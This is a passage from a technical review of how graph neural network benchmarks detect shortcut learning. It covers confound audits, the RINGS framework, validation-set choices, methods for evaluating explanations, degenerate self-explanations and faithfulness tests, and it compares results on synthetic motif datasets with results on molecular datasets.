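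The calculation also works backwards. Let s be the share of graphs on which a network follows the base and g the share on which it guesses. Its accuracy is a = 1 − 2g/3 when base and motif agree, and c = 1 − s − 2g/3 when they conflict. Therefore

s = a − c and g = 3(1 − a)/2.

This gives s = 0.3 and g = 0 for the base-following network, and s = 0 and g = 0.3 for the guessing one. The standard Spurious-Motif test set of 6,000 graphs contains about 2,000 where base and motif agree and 4,000 where they conflict, so this requires no new data.

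A real network may add up evidence from both cues instead of switching between them. In that case, s measures how often the base decides the result. Errors on the conflict set also help distinguish reliance on the base from guessing. A network that follows the base gives the base's label whenever it is wrong, while a guessing network divides its errors evenly between the two wrong labels. A network that relies on the base alone scores 0% on the conflict set, compared with about 33% for random guessing among the three labels.

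Researchers already report accuracy on images separately for samples that agree with a suspected bias and samples that conflict with it. *Say My Name* (2024), which presents a method for discovering biases in image classifiers, gives both figures alongside the average.

*Debiasing Graph Neural Networks via Learning Disentangled Causal Substructure* (2022), which introduced DisC, tests graph networks on two sets of handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds. One set has the same link between digit and colour as the training set, and the other has none. As the link became stronger, accuracy rose on the biased set, roughly matching the strength of the link, and fell sharply on the unbiased set. A network that relied only on colour would produce this pattern. A single score of 90% on the biased set at a link strength of 0.9 would be much weaker evidence of reliance on colour, because a network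 that recognised 90% of the digits by shape would score the same.

### Auditing a dataset before use

Researchers can find many confounds before training a GNN. The quickest check is to train a simple classifier, such as a decision tree, separately on the number of nodes, the number of edges, and the degree histogram (how many nodes have each degree). If a classifier beats chance, the statistic it was trained on correlates with the label.

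A correlation between a graph statistic and the label isn't always a flaw, since the intended property may affect the statistic. In Spurious-Motif, house and cycle motifs have different node degrees even when the bases are random. An audit for such correlations can't show whether a GNN will use the statistic, but it does provide a baseline. If a GNN scores no higher than a classifier given only the degree histogram, its score is no evidence that it learned anything else.

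The most thorough recent version of this check comes from von Moos, Alain and Rieck (2026), in *Measuring Structure in Graph Benchmark Datasets Using Graph Invariants*. They feed fixed descriptions of each graph to XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees:

- **sum** adds up the node features, together with the features of adjacent edges if there are any.
- **agg** also adds them up after each of several rounds of passing features to neighbours, without any trained weights. Its first two entries correspond to P and D in the Sum task.
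- **I** is a long list of structural statistics that don't depend on how the nodes are numbered.
- **S** contains four of those statistics, which together distinguish as many pairs of graphs as the whole list does on a standard test of expressive power.

Von Moos and colleagues recommend fitting these inputs and their combinations to every new dataset. On 26 existing datasets, agg with I often matched published GNNs and transformers, and on new maximum-flow datasets it beat all the reported models by a wide margin. On BACE, a molecular dataset, the summed features alone did as well as agg with I. The researchers suggest that structure probably plays only a marginal role when the statistics add nothing to the features. That inference is limited, because the relevant structure could be something the listed statistics don't measure.

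They also matched molecules from different datasets on number of nodes, number of edges and average squared degree, then trained a classifier to tell which dataset each molecule came from. Accuracy ranged from 57.9% to 88.7%, depending on the pair of datasets, compared with 50% for guessing. Matching two classes on these three numbers may therefore leave many other differences between them.

The next step is to remove or randomise part of the data and train again. What a result means depends on what the change leaves intact:

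| Change | Number of nodes | Number of edges | Each node's degree | Node features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all edges | Kept | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| Draw the same number of edges at random | Kept | Kept | Lost | Kept |
| Rewire edges without changing any degree | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Replace the features with noise | Kept | Kept | Kept | Lost |

If accuracy stays high after the third change, the exact pattern of connections wasn't necessary. If it stays high after the second but not the first, the number of edges is the most likely explanation. Each network has to be trained from scratch on the changed data, because the aim is to find out what information the data contain.

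Karn and Jensen also applied this approach to existing fake-news benchmarks, rewiring edges as well as shuffling features. They found surprisingly few earlier papers that had compared GNNs with MLPs on the same features.

*Adaptive Node Feature Selection For Graph Neural Networks* (2025) estimates how much the edges contribute in node-level tasks by breaking the link between node features and labels. It does this in two ways, by replacing the features with Gaussian noise and by permuting them among the nodes. The GNN did better with noise on every dataset tested, so the estimate depends on which method is used.

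### RINGS

In *No Metric to Rule Them All*, Coupette, Wayland and colleagues (2025) introduce RINGS, a framework that evaluates graph-learning datasets by altering their edges or node features. They argue that a good dataset should have relevant information in both the edges and the features, and that the two should not duplicate each other. RINGS has one measure for each requirement.

The first measure, performance separability, is the difference between a network's results on two versions of a dataset. Coupette and colleagues compared the original with five altered versions. Three changed the edges by removing them all, adding every possible edge, or replacing them with random ones. The other two replaced the features with random ones or with a unique code for each node. For every version, they tuned a GCN, a GIN and a GAT, and ran the best of them 100 times.

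They then compared the distributions of scores using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 80 of 100 runs on one version score 75% or less, but only 30 of 100 runs on the other do, the gap at that point is 0.5. A permutation test checks whether a gap is larger than chance would produce. If the task needs both edges and features, scores should be higher on the original than on any of the five altered versions.

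The second measure, mode complementarity, uses neither labels nor a trained network. For each graph, it takes the distances between all pairs of nodes twice, once based on the edges (D_S) and once based on the features (D_F). It scales each set so that the largest distance is 1, and averages the differences:

γ = Σ |D_S(u, v) − D_F(u, v)| / (n² − n), where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different nodes.

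Suppose three nodes A, B and C have edge-based distances AB = 0.5, BC = 0.5 and AC = 1, and feature-based distances AB = 1, BC = 0.5 and AC = 0.5. The differences are 0.5, 0 and 0.5, so γ = 1/3. A value of 0 would mean that the features only repeat the information in the edges.

A related score, mode diversity, measures whether the edges or the features vary enough to be useful. It is 1 − |1 − 2d|, where d is the average scaled distance. The score is 0 if all nodes are equally far apart or all distances are zero. For the edges in the example, d = 2/3, so the diversity is also 2/3.

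Coupette and colleagues evaluated 13 popular datasets:

| Datasets | Result for performance separability | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| MolHIV, NCI1 | The original beat every altered version | Keep |
| Peptides | Close to passing | Keep |
| COLLAB | The original beat every altered version | Drop, because of low diversity |
| IMDB-B, IMDB-M | Mixed | Drop, because of low diversity |
| Enzymes | Better without any edges | Drop |
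| Proteins | Failed every requirement | Drop |
| MUTAG | Features uninformative, edges unclear | Find a more suitable task |
| AIDS, DD, Reddit-B, Reddit-M | Failed every requirement | Find a more suitable task |

Only three of the 13 datasets passed the separability test outright. On DD, a set of protein structures, networks did better with random edges than with the real ones. The Reddit datasets also failed, but their edges and features are both diverse, so Coupette and colleagues think these datasets could support better tasks.

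An altered version of a dataset can produce higher test scores for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the original. On Reddit-B, unique node codes gave higher scores than the real features. If the codes number the nodes from 1 in each graph, the code for node 50 appears only in graphs with at least 50 nodes, so a model can easily infer graph size from the codes.

RINGS also can't distinguish an intended property from a confound of the same kind. On Spurious-Motif at b = 0.9, with test graphs from the training distribution, randomising the edges would destroy both the motif and the base. Accuracy would fall and RINGS would count the edges as informative, even though a network could score 90% on the original graphs from the base alone.

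### Seeds, validation sets and early stopping

Scores also depend on the random seed and on choices in the training procedure. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues at b = 0.60, DIR scored 48.72% (standard deviation 14.8 points) and ERM scored 55.48% (4.84 points). If each average came from five runs, the standard error of the difference is √((14.8² + 4.84²)/5) ≈ 7.0 points. This is larger than the 6.8-point difference itself, so these results can't show which method is better. By the same calculation, ERM's drop of 9.9 points between b = 0.33 and b = 0.90 has a standard error of only 2.6 points, so it is probably real.

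Repeating the training on one generated dataset captures only part of the uncertainty. Another run of the generator would produce somewhat different graphs, and any one dataset may contain an extra correlation by chance. Generating a new dataset for each seed includes this variation with little extra work.

Results also depend on which validation set researchers use to select a version of the network. *OoD-Bench* (2021) distinguishes validation sets that follow the training distribution, the test distribution, or neither. *DIVE* (2024), which proposes a method for graphs, describes using a validation set shifted from the training distribution as standard practice in its field, and also gives results for an unshifted set.

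The choice can matter more than the training method. Gui and colleagues made both selections for ERM:

| Split | Unshifted validation | Shifted validation |
|---|---|---|
| GOOD-HIV, size, concept shift | 44.75 | 63.26 |
| GOOD-SST2, sentence length, concept shift | 67.26 | 72.43 |
| GOOD-CMNIST, colour, concept shift | 40.80 | 42.87 |
| GOOD-Motif, base, concept shift | 80.87 | 81.44 |
| GOOD-Motif, base, covariate shift | 69.97 | 68.66 |

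The GOOD-HIV score measures how well a network ranks active molecules above inactive ones, and a random order scores 50. Networks chosen using unshifted validation data scored below 50, and networks chosen using shifted validation data scored 18.5 points higher than those. On GOOD-Motif, the two methods differed by about a point, sometimes in favor of one and sometimes the other.

Validating on shifted data doesn't always improve even test accuracy. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of shifts in real data, found that it worked as well as unshifted validation or better for its baseline models, but cites Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who found the opposite on DomainBed, another collection of datasets. One possible reason for the difference is that WILDS datasets tend to have many more environments.

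An unshifted validation set is the right choice for testing whether ordinary training leads to a shortcut, because a shifted set filters out the versions of the model that rely most on the confound. With a shifted set, a high test score shows only that training at some point produced a version that could do without the confound, and that the researcher had the data to identify it.

Early stopping on a shifted validation set can also have the opposite effect, by ending training before the network has learned much from the graphs that contradict the base. This may have happened when Wu and colleagues used it on Spurious-Motif. If a network learns the base first, its validation accuracy stays near 33% during that phase, however much its training accuracy improves.

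Their limit of five epochs without improvement may also have been very short. Wu and colleagues write that they used gradient descent for this dataset and stochastic gradient descent for two others. If that means one update per epoch, training could stop after five updates without progress. This might partly explain why ERM scored only 43% even with balanced bases. Plotting accuracy on agreeing and conflicting graphs after every epoch, without early stopping, would show whether the model learns the motif later.

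## What explanations show about what was learned

Shifted tests can detect reliance on a confound only if the researcher thought to vary it. Explanations might also reveal confounds that nobody suspected, because an explanation is a subgraph or set of scores meant to show which parts of the input a prediction depends on. A correct explanation identifies the subgraph the network uses. In generated graphs, the researcher knows which subgraph determines the label, but comparing an explanation with that subgraph shows whether the explanation is correct only if the network learned the intended property.

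### Scoring an explanation on BA-2Motifs

BA-2Motifs is one of the standard datasets for this comparison. Each graph consists of a Barabási–Albert base graph with 20 nodes and a motif with five, either a house or a cycle, which fixes the label. All nodes have the same features. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a GNN to classify the graphs, and check its accuracy.
2. Run an explanation method, or explainer, on the trained network for each test graph. GNNExplainer, the first one designed for GNNs, learns a weight for each edge, looking for a small subgraph that preserves the network's prediction.
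3. Compare the edge scores with the edges of the motif.

Precision is the share of the selected edges that belong to the motif. AUROC, which doesn't require a cutoff, is the probability that a random motif edge scores higher than a random edge from the rest of the graph, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Jaccard index divides the number of edges in both the explanation and the motif by the number in at least one of them.

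The same explanation can look perfect on one measure and mediocre on another. Suppose an explainer gives a score of 1 to the three edges of a house motif's roof and 0 to all other edges. The house has six edges, so precision is 3/3 = 1 and the Jaccard index is 3/6 = 0.5. Half of the house's edges score higher than every edge outside the house and the other half tie with the outside edges, so AUROC is 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.75.

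### One motif as the default

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) objected in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* that comparing explanations to the ground truth can penalise correct ones. A network may need only the roof to recognise a house motif. If it has to tell two motifs apart, it can look for one and treat the other as the default.

In BA-2Motifs, each graph contains either a house or a cycle. A network could compute −1 + 2h, where h is 1 if it detects a house and 0 otherwise, and predict "house" if the result is positive. For a graph with a cycle, the result is −1 whether or not we delete the cycle. An explainer that scores the cycle no higher than the rest of the graph is therefore right about this network, but its AUROC on those graphs is 0.5. If it marks every house perfectly, its average over the two classes is 0.75. An explainer that always marks the motif would score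 1, although half its explanations would be wrong.

Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, describes the other pitfalls that Faber and colleagues identified:

- **Redundant evidence.** If part of a motif is enough for the right answer, we shouldn't expect an explainer to find all of it. A house is a five-node cycle with one extra edge across it, so a network could separate the two motifs by detecting the triangle that this edge creates.
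- **Trivial explanations.** An explainer can score well by marking a node's nearest neighbours, or the nodes that rank highly on PageRank (a measure of how central a node is), without using the network at all.
- **Weak or misaligned networks.** If the network classifies poorly, or its architecture forces it to use other parts of the graph, a low overlap may be the network's fault and not the explainer's.

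BA-2Motifs may also let a network classify graphs by their number of edges. In the usual version, each new node in the base adds one edge, so the base has 19 edges. The motif and one connecting edge bring the total to 25 in every graph with a cycle and 26 in every graph with a house. A network with sum pooling can therefore separate the classes by adding up the degrees, which come to 50 or 52. All edges then contribute equally to the prediction, so no small subgraph explains it.

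A common alternative to ground truth is to delete the part of the graph that an explanation highlights and see whether the prediction changes. Faber and colleagues objected to that too, because if a class requires motif A or motif B and a graph contains both, deleting either one changes nothing, so both look unimportant. Deletion also produces graphs unlike those the network trained on. They therefore preferred generated data, but with better designs. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* includes three benchmarks, called infection, community and saturation. GNNExplainer and another explainer designed for graphs did poorly on them. Simpler gradient-based methods had mixed results, and no method did well on all three.

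*GInX-Eval* (2023) checks the ground truth itself by removing edges and retraining the network. Accuracy should fall if the removed edges were informative. The paper also compares a dozen explainers with three reference scorings: random scores, the true motif, and the true motif with its scores inverted. However, the retrained network may rely on a cue that the original did not use.

### ShapeGGen

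Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, responded to the pitfalls with a generator, ShapeGGen. It joins many small subgraphs, each containing a copy of a chosen motif, into one large graph. Each node's label depends on how many motifs lie in its neighbourhood, and those motifs are the ground-truth explanation. Researchers can vary the motif, the degree distribution, the homophily and the share of node features that correlate with the label. If several explanations are equally valid, the accuracy measure takes the highest Jaccard index over all of them.

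Agarwal and colleagues say that the ground truth from ShapeGGen is not prone to problems from redundant explanations, trivial explanations or weak networks. A generator can make it harder to find motifs by trivial means, but it can't determine what a trained network will use. This is a concern because the label-correlated node features give the network a second source of information about the label. A network that relies on them doesn't need to count motifs, so comparing its explanations with the motifs would be a mistake, one that Agarwal and colleagues warn about.

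They tested eight explainers on a three-layer GIN and a GCN. They also measured unfaithfulness, which compares the network's output p on the full input with its output q when it gets only the top 25% of nodes, edges or features:

unfaithfulness = 1 − exp(−KL(p ‖ q)).

KL is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the outputs are identical, the unfaithfulness is 0. If the network gives one of two classes a probability of 90% on the full input and 50% on the explanation, KL is 0.37 and the unfaithfulness is 0.31.

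SubgraphX, which searches for connected subgraphs, did best overall. Its explanations were about 2.5 times as accurate as the other methods' average, and their unfaithfulness was about 65% lower. Explainers did much better on triangle motifs than on house motifs, where unfaithfulness averaged 0.75. Explanations based on node features were barely better than random ones, even for the best method.

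The fixed cutoff of 25% can keep accuracy scores low even when an explainer finds every motif node. If the motifs make up 5 of the 40 nodes in a neighbourhood, the explainer has to select 10, so its Jaccard index can't exceed 5/10.

The test closest to shortcut detection involved a protected attribute, a node feature representing a trait such as gender. In one version of the data, Agarwal and colleagues made the labels depend strongly on this attribute, so flipping it should have changed the explanations. Most explainers gave similar explanations before and after the flip. The explainers may have failed to detect the network's reliance on the attribute, or the network may have relied on it less than intended.

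The ranking of explainers didn't carry over to real data either. According to Chaszczewicz, SubgraphX led on the generated data, but gradient-based methods did better on three real datasets in the same paper. Other comparisons have favoured either SubgraphX or gradient-based methods, depending on the dataset and the architecture.

### MixMotif

All these benchmarks give an explainer a higher score for finding the motif. To test whether explanations can expose a shortcut, researchers need a network that relies on something other than the motif. An explainer should then score low when its explanations are compared with the motif.

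*Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives reasons to doubt that standard explainers would pass such a test. Most of them search for the smallest subgraph that preserves the prediction, but several subgraphs may do this for different reasons. A subgraph may also be so unlike the training graphs that the network's output on it means little. Zhao and colleagues ran GNNExplainer twice on a sentence about a film, represented as a graph of words, that the network had classified as positive. One run selected "definitely win some hearts" and the other selected "win academy awards", although the sentence said the film wouldn't win any.

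Their remedy is to require that the network also process the subgraph in a similar way to the full graph. They group the network's internal states into about 20 clusters and describe each state by its distances to the cluster centres. The explainer then minimises

difference in prediction + λ · difference in these distances, summed over layers.

MixMotif tests explainers on networks whose bias the researchers know. For one method, the AUROC against the motif fell from 0.795 to 0.266 when the network was biased, meaning that a random motif edge outranked a random edge from elsewhere only 27% of the time. This is roughly the score a good explainer should produce here, because a biased network relies on other parts of the graph, though the same score on BA-2Motifs would count as a bad failure.

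An explainer that always marked the motif would have scored well on BA-2Motifs and missed the bias. A MixMotif result is only as reliable as the evidence that the network learned the bias, so researchers should first confirm on a conflict test set that it relies on the confound.

### Networks that explain themselves

The explainers discussed so far work on a network after training. Self-explaining networks produce the explanation as part of the prediction. An extractor e selects a subgraph R = e(G), and a classifier g predicts the label from R, so the output is g(e(G)). DIR and GSAT, which appeared in the Spurious-Motif results, both work this way. Since the classifier receives only R, it seems the explanation must contain whatever the prediction depends on.

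Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, show that this is wrong. The extractor has access to the whole graph, so it can predict the label itself and encode it in what it passes to the classifier.

Their dataset RBGV makes this easy to follow. Each graph contains red and blue nodes with random edges, and the label is 1 if there are more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, both isolated, so neither carries any information about the label. A network can nevertheless classify every graph correctly as follows:

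| Graph | Extractor selects | Classifier predicts |
|---|---|---|
| At least as many red nodes as blue | The green node | 0 |
| More blue nodes than red | The violet node | 1 |

The prediction depends entirely on the red and blue nodes, but the explanation contains none of them. Azzolin and colleagues call such explanations degenerate. Swapping green and violet in both the extractor and the classifier gives another perfectly accurate network with the opposite explanations. Green could therefore stand for 0 in one training run and 1 in another, so comparing explanations from several runs may reveal the code.

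The code requires the extractor to score an isolated node based on nodes elsewhere in the graph. The networks in the experiments could do this because each layer included a sum over all nodes.

### Why ordinary training can produce a code

Training can favour such a code because self-explaining networks usually carry a penalty for large explanations. In GSAT, a node at the baseline score r adds no penalty, while a fully selected node with a score of 1 adds

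λ · ln(1/r).

With r = 0.7 and λ = 1, each selected node adds 0.36 to the loss. A five-node house motif adds 1.78, so a one-node code has the lower total loss if both lead to perfect classification.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that degenerate explanations can reach the lowest possible loss for five types of self-explaining network, including GSAT and also SMGNN, whose loss penalises each selected node. The proof assumes that the extractor makes all-or-nothing selections and that each class has a node that appears in every graph. A second theorem extends the result to small subgraphs that needn't appear in every graph. If they are no larger than the intended motif, using them as a code gives a loss at least as low as selecting the motif. The theorems show that the loss allows degenerate solutions, but not how often training produces them.

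Azzolin and colleagues trained networks with their normal losses, choosing settings that encouraged small explanations. MNISTsp represents handwritten digits as superpixel graphs. SST2P represents short texts as graphs of words and adds an isolated comma and full stop to each text's graph. The rejection column gives the share of explanations that failed a test described below.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy (%) | Rejected (%) | What the explanations highlighted |
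|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | Green and violet nodes |
| RBGV | DIR, selecting 1% of nodes | 98.0 | 70.2 | Green and violet nodes |
| MNISTsp | SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | Background |
| MNISTsp | GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | The digit |
| SST2P | DIR, selecting 10% of nodes | 82.5 | 49.5 | Punctuation and common function words |
| SST2P | SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | Emotional words |
| SST2P | GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | The whole graph |

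Degenerate explanations sometimes occur without anyone intending them. SMGNN selected background on the digits but sensible words on the texts. Comparing its explanations with ground truth would have revealed the failure on the digits, where SMGNN's AUROC was 43.2%, against 82.5% for GSAT.

On RBGV, requiring small explanations may be part of the problem. In a graph with 30 red and 20 blue nodes, an explanation that guarantees the answer "at least as many red as blue", whatever happens to the other nodes, must include at least 20 red nodes. An extractor limited to 1% of the nodes can't select that many, so it can only be accurate by using a code. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) makes the similar but more general point that, for only some tasks, the explanations these networks extract match the smallest subgraphs that guarantee the prediction, and that faithful explanations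 can be prohibitively large.

### Testing the faithfulness measures

Faithfulness measures are supposed to detect explanations that don't match the network's behaviour. Most check either sufficiency (the prediction should stay the same if the rest of the graph changes) or necessity (the prediction should change if the explanation changes).

*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) offers evidence in favour of measuring necessity and sufficiency. On three datasets with known motifs, explainers that scored well on a combined measure of the two also tended to match the motif. But this comparison treats the motif as the correct explanation, so it can't show whether the measures would reject a wrong explanation of a network that uses something else.

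To test the measures directly, Azzolin and colleagues needed explanations they knew to be wrong, so they trained GSAT, DIR and SMGNN to select uninformative nodes as codes. In most cases this reduced accuracy little or not at all. A provider could do the same to conceal that a network uses a sensitive attribute. Azzolin and colleagues allowed each measure up to 50 changes per graph and counted how many explanations it rejected. A sufficiency measure rejects an explanation if any change alters the prediction, and a necessity measure rejects it if any change leaves the prediction the same. Since all the explanations were meant to be wrong, a higher rejection rate is better. The ranges are percentages across the three networks.

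| Change to the graph | RBGV | MNISTsp | MUTAG | SST2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the explanation (Fid−) | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| Remove the explanation (Fid+) | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| Exchange the rest with another graph's (Suf) | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| Delete random edges outside the explanation (RFid−) | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Delete random nodes and edges outside it (EST) | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

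The low scores on RBGV follow from how each measure works. RFid− deletes edges, which doesn't change the number of red and blue nodes, so it can't affect a network that only counts them. Suf takes the other graph from the same class, where the majority colour is usually the same. Fid− keeps only the green node, which leaves no red or blue nodes. The extractor treats this tie as "at least as many", so it selects green again and the prediction is unchanged. Measures of necessity fail for a different reason. Removing the green node deprives the classifier of its code, so the node looks important.

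The last row is the measure that Azzolin and colleagues propose, the Extension Sufficiency Test. For an explanation R of a graph G, it is defined as

EST(R, G) = max d( g(e(G)), g(e(G′)) ), over all G′ with R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G,

where d is a distance between predictions. Checking every G′ would take too long, so the test samples them. It always keeps the explanation, keeps each other node with probability 1/2, and then does the same with the remaining edges. It reports the largest change it finds, so one revealing sample is enough.

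EST was at or near the top in nearly every comparison, but it missed about half the explanations on RBGV, probably because random deletion seldom reverses a large majority. With 12 red and 8 blue nodes, one random sample leaves more blue than red with probability 0.13, so 50 samples will almost certainly include a reversal. With 60 red and 20 blue nodes, the chance per sample is a few in a million. Drawing more samples raised the rejection rate for GSAT to about 65%. Deleting mostly nodes of one colour would work far better, but an auditor would have to suspect that colour mattered.

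EST can also reject a faithful explanation, because deleting nodes may produce graphs so unusual that the network fails on them. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk to miss fewer bad explanations. It also can't detect an explanation that includes too much. On SST2P, GSAT selected the whole graph, so there was nothing left to delete and its rejection rate was zero. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explanations, points out that the full input always counts as faithful, so a faithfulness score needs to be paired with a measure of the explanation's size.

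### When agreement with the motif is evidence

High overlap is evidence that a network uses the motif only if networks that don't use it tend to have lower overlap. Suppose a network is equally likely to use the motif or the base, and an explainer gives a high AUROC for 90% of networks that use the motif. If it also gives a high AUROC for 80% of networks that use the base, a high AUROC raises the probability that a network uses the motif only from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%. If it does so for 10% of networks that use the base, the probability rises to 90%.

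Researchers can estimate the second figure by running the explainer on networks trained to use the confound, as in MixMotif. Using an untrained network as a control takes less compute. Chaszczewicz describes an experiment on images by Adebayo and colleagues in which only two of the tested methods fully passed such checks. Many of the others produced similar-looking explanations whether the network was properly trained, had random weights or was trained on random labels. If an explainer marks houses just as well in an untrained GNN, its overlap with the motif is not evidence of what the GNN learned in training.

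Agreement also loses its value if the model was trained to produce it. Azzolin and colleagues trained GSAT and SMGNN to select the digit on CPatchMNIST, the dataset in which two coloured patches match the label. The models' explanations agreed with the digit with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 99%. When the researchers replaced the colours with those of another class, accuracy fell from almost 100% to 3.4% for GSAT and 0.1% for SMGNN. Methods that train with corrected explanations, such as XIGL, therefore also need this kind of test, although XIGL constrains gradients rather than a separate extractor.

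Low overlap is ambiguous for the reasons Faber and colleagues gave. The network may treat one motif as a default, use only part of it, or rely on a confound. With generated graphs, the researcher can distinguish these cases by editing the graph. Replacing a house with a cycle while keeping the base should change the prediction if the network uses either motif, even if it treats one as the default. If replacing the base while keeping the house also changes the prediction, an explanation may help the researcher find which part of the base is responsible, and the researcher can test this by editing that part.

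## From generated graphs to real ones

Researchers can replace the house in a generated graph with a cycle and keep the base, because a program built the graph by joining the base and the house. Nobody has a record of such parts for a molecule or a social network, so researchers mostly have to judge a method on real graphs by its test scores. If resistance to planted shortcuts carries over, methods that do well on generated graphs should also do well on real ones.

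### Motifs and molecules

*Raising the Bar in Graph OOD Generalization* compares 15 methods on GOOD-Motif and on eight splits of molecular data. Two come from GOOD-HIV, where the network predicts whether a molecule inhibits HIV. The other six come from DrugOOD, a drug-discovery benchmark that uses two measures of potency, IC50 and EC50. The test molecules differ from the training molecules in scaffold (their core structure), in size, or in the assay that measured their activity. The molecular scores measure how well a method ranks the molecules, and a random ranking scores 50.

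| Method | Motif, new base | Motif, new sizes | HIV, new scaffolds | HIV, new sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60.93 | 46.63 | 69.55 | 59.19 |
| DisC | 65.08 | 42.23 | 58.85 | 49.33 |
| GREA | 59.91 | 47.36 | 71.98 | 60.11 |
| IGM | 74.69 | 52.01 | 71.36 | 62.54 |
| MPHIL | 76.23 | 58.43 | 74.69 | 66.84 |

GREA and IGM recombine estimated parts of different graphs. MPHIL, the paper's own method, represents each class by several typical points and assigns a graph to the class with the nearest point.

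DisC beats ERM by 4 points on new bases but trails it by about 10 on both HIV splits. IGM beats ERM in all four columns but trails it by 2 to 4 points on four of the six DrugOOD splits.

DisC's results vary widely between papers. *Pruning Spurious Subgraphs for Graph Out-of-Distribtuion Generalization* (2025), which introduces a method called PrunE, reports 51.08% for DisC on new bases and 68.66% for ERM, reversing their order. On the HIV splits, it reports DisC only 1 to 2 points behind ERM. The two papers' DisC scores on new bases are 14 points apart, so one method's results can't settle whether resistance to shortcuts carries over to real graphs.

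The rankings of all 15 methods use more of the data. Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings of n methods through the difference d between each method's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones, and about 0 for unrelated ones. For new bases and new HIV scaffolds, Σd² is 416, so ρ = 1 − 2,496/3,360 ≈ 0.26. The same calculation for the other molecular splits gives:

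| Molecular split | Scaffold | Size | Assay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD-HIV | 0.26 | 0.68 | – |
| DrugOOD, IC50 | −0.04 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| DrugOOD, EC50 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.61 |

Seven of the eight correlations are positive, with an average of 0.33. But with only 15 methods, a correlation has to exceed about 0.52 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and only three do. The 95% confidence interval around 0.26 runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.7, which includes both mild disagreement and strong agreement. Even this wide interval assumes that the methods are independent, and several are variations on one idea.

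Rankings can also agree weakly between two real datasets. The rankings for new scaffolds on HIV and on IC50 have a correlation of 0.26, although both datasets consist of molecules.

Much of the agreement comes from the four newest methods, GALA, IGM, EQuAD and MPHIL, which are also the top four on new bases. Without them, the correlation falls from 0.26 to −0.56 for HIV scaffolds and from 0.68 to 0.20 for HIV sizes. Some decline is expected, since dropping the top scorers narrows the range of scores. But publication bias may explain part of the agreement, because a new method that does well on motifs and badly on molecules is less likely to be published.

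### The same comparison with a confound

More fundamentally, these columns are weak evidence about shortcuts. Their training and test sets are the same sizes as those in GOOD-Motif's covariate splits, where neither the base nor the graph's size is related to the label in training. A good score on those splits shows that a network can handle unfamiliar graphs, but it doesn't show much about whether the network can resist a planted shortcut.

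The PrunE experiments include a better comparison, with concept shift in both the generated and the real data. In the generated motif data, the base graph predicts the label in training but not at test. The HIV data consists of real molecules, split so that molecule size relates to the label differently in training than at test.

| Method | GOOD-Motif, base | GOOD-HIV, size |
|---|---|---|
| GSAT | 76.07 | 56.76 |
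| GREA | 78.27 | 60.07 |
| IRM | 80.71 | 59.90 |
| ERM | 81.44 | 63.26 |
| VREx | 81.56 | 60.23 |
| CIGA | 81.68 | 73.62 |
| AIA | 82.51 | 74.21 |
| PrunE | 90.28 | 79.50 |

The two rankings have a correlation of 0.95. ERM, VREx and CIGA are within a quarter of a point of each other on the motifs, so another set of runs could easily reorder them, but the correlation would stay near 0.9 in any order. For the same eight methods on the covariate versions of these splits, the correlation is only 0.40.

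This is the best evidence here that resistance to a planted shortcut carries over to real graphs, though it rests on eight methods and one pair of datasets. The size of the benefit doesn't carry over, since CIGA beats ERM by 0.2 points on the motifs and by 10 on the molecules. The confound in the molecular dataset is also known and part of the benchmark's design, so the result doesn't show what happens with confounds nobody has identified.

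### A motif for every class

A method can score well on both kinds of data for different reasons. Many of these methods assume that real graphs are built like motif datasets, where one subgraph determines the label and can be separated from the rest of the graph.

PrunE states the assumption formally. For every class there is a stable subgraph C, and the label is a function of C plus noise that is independent of the graph. The method gives each edge a probability of being kept, then trains with the ordinary classification error and two additional terms:

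- The first is (share of edges kept − η)², where η is a budget such as 0.75. It forces the network to drop some edges.
- The second takes the edges with the lowest scores, for example the bottom half, and pushes their probabilities towards 1 divided by the number of edges in the graph.

Removing an edge that helps predict the label would raise the classification error, so the network should drop uninformative edges first. This can leave some spurious edges in place, but PrunE is less likely to damage C than a method that tries to pick out C directly. On new bases, it scores 91.48%, close to the 92.6% that ERM reaches on familiar graphs.

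The proof that PrunE keeps only C relies on C being the same in every graph with a given label. This holds in GOOD-Motif, where every graph in the "house" class contains the same house. It is much less plausible for molecules, because different structures may inhibit HIV in different ways, and molecules that don't inhibit it need not share a subgraph.

Some properties belong to the graph as a whole. Connectedness is a property of the whole hexagon, and in the Sum task every node contributes to the label. In both cases, a method that extracts a subgraph has no sensible part to extract.

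Even when one part of a molecule determines its label, that part may be hard to separate from the rest. *Raising the Bar in Graph OOD Generalization* points out that the boundary between the two is often indistinct in real graphs, and that the relevant parts of molecules from different classes may differ by a single atom or bond. The house, cycle and crane motifs in synthetic graphs differ from one another much more.

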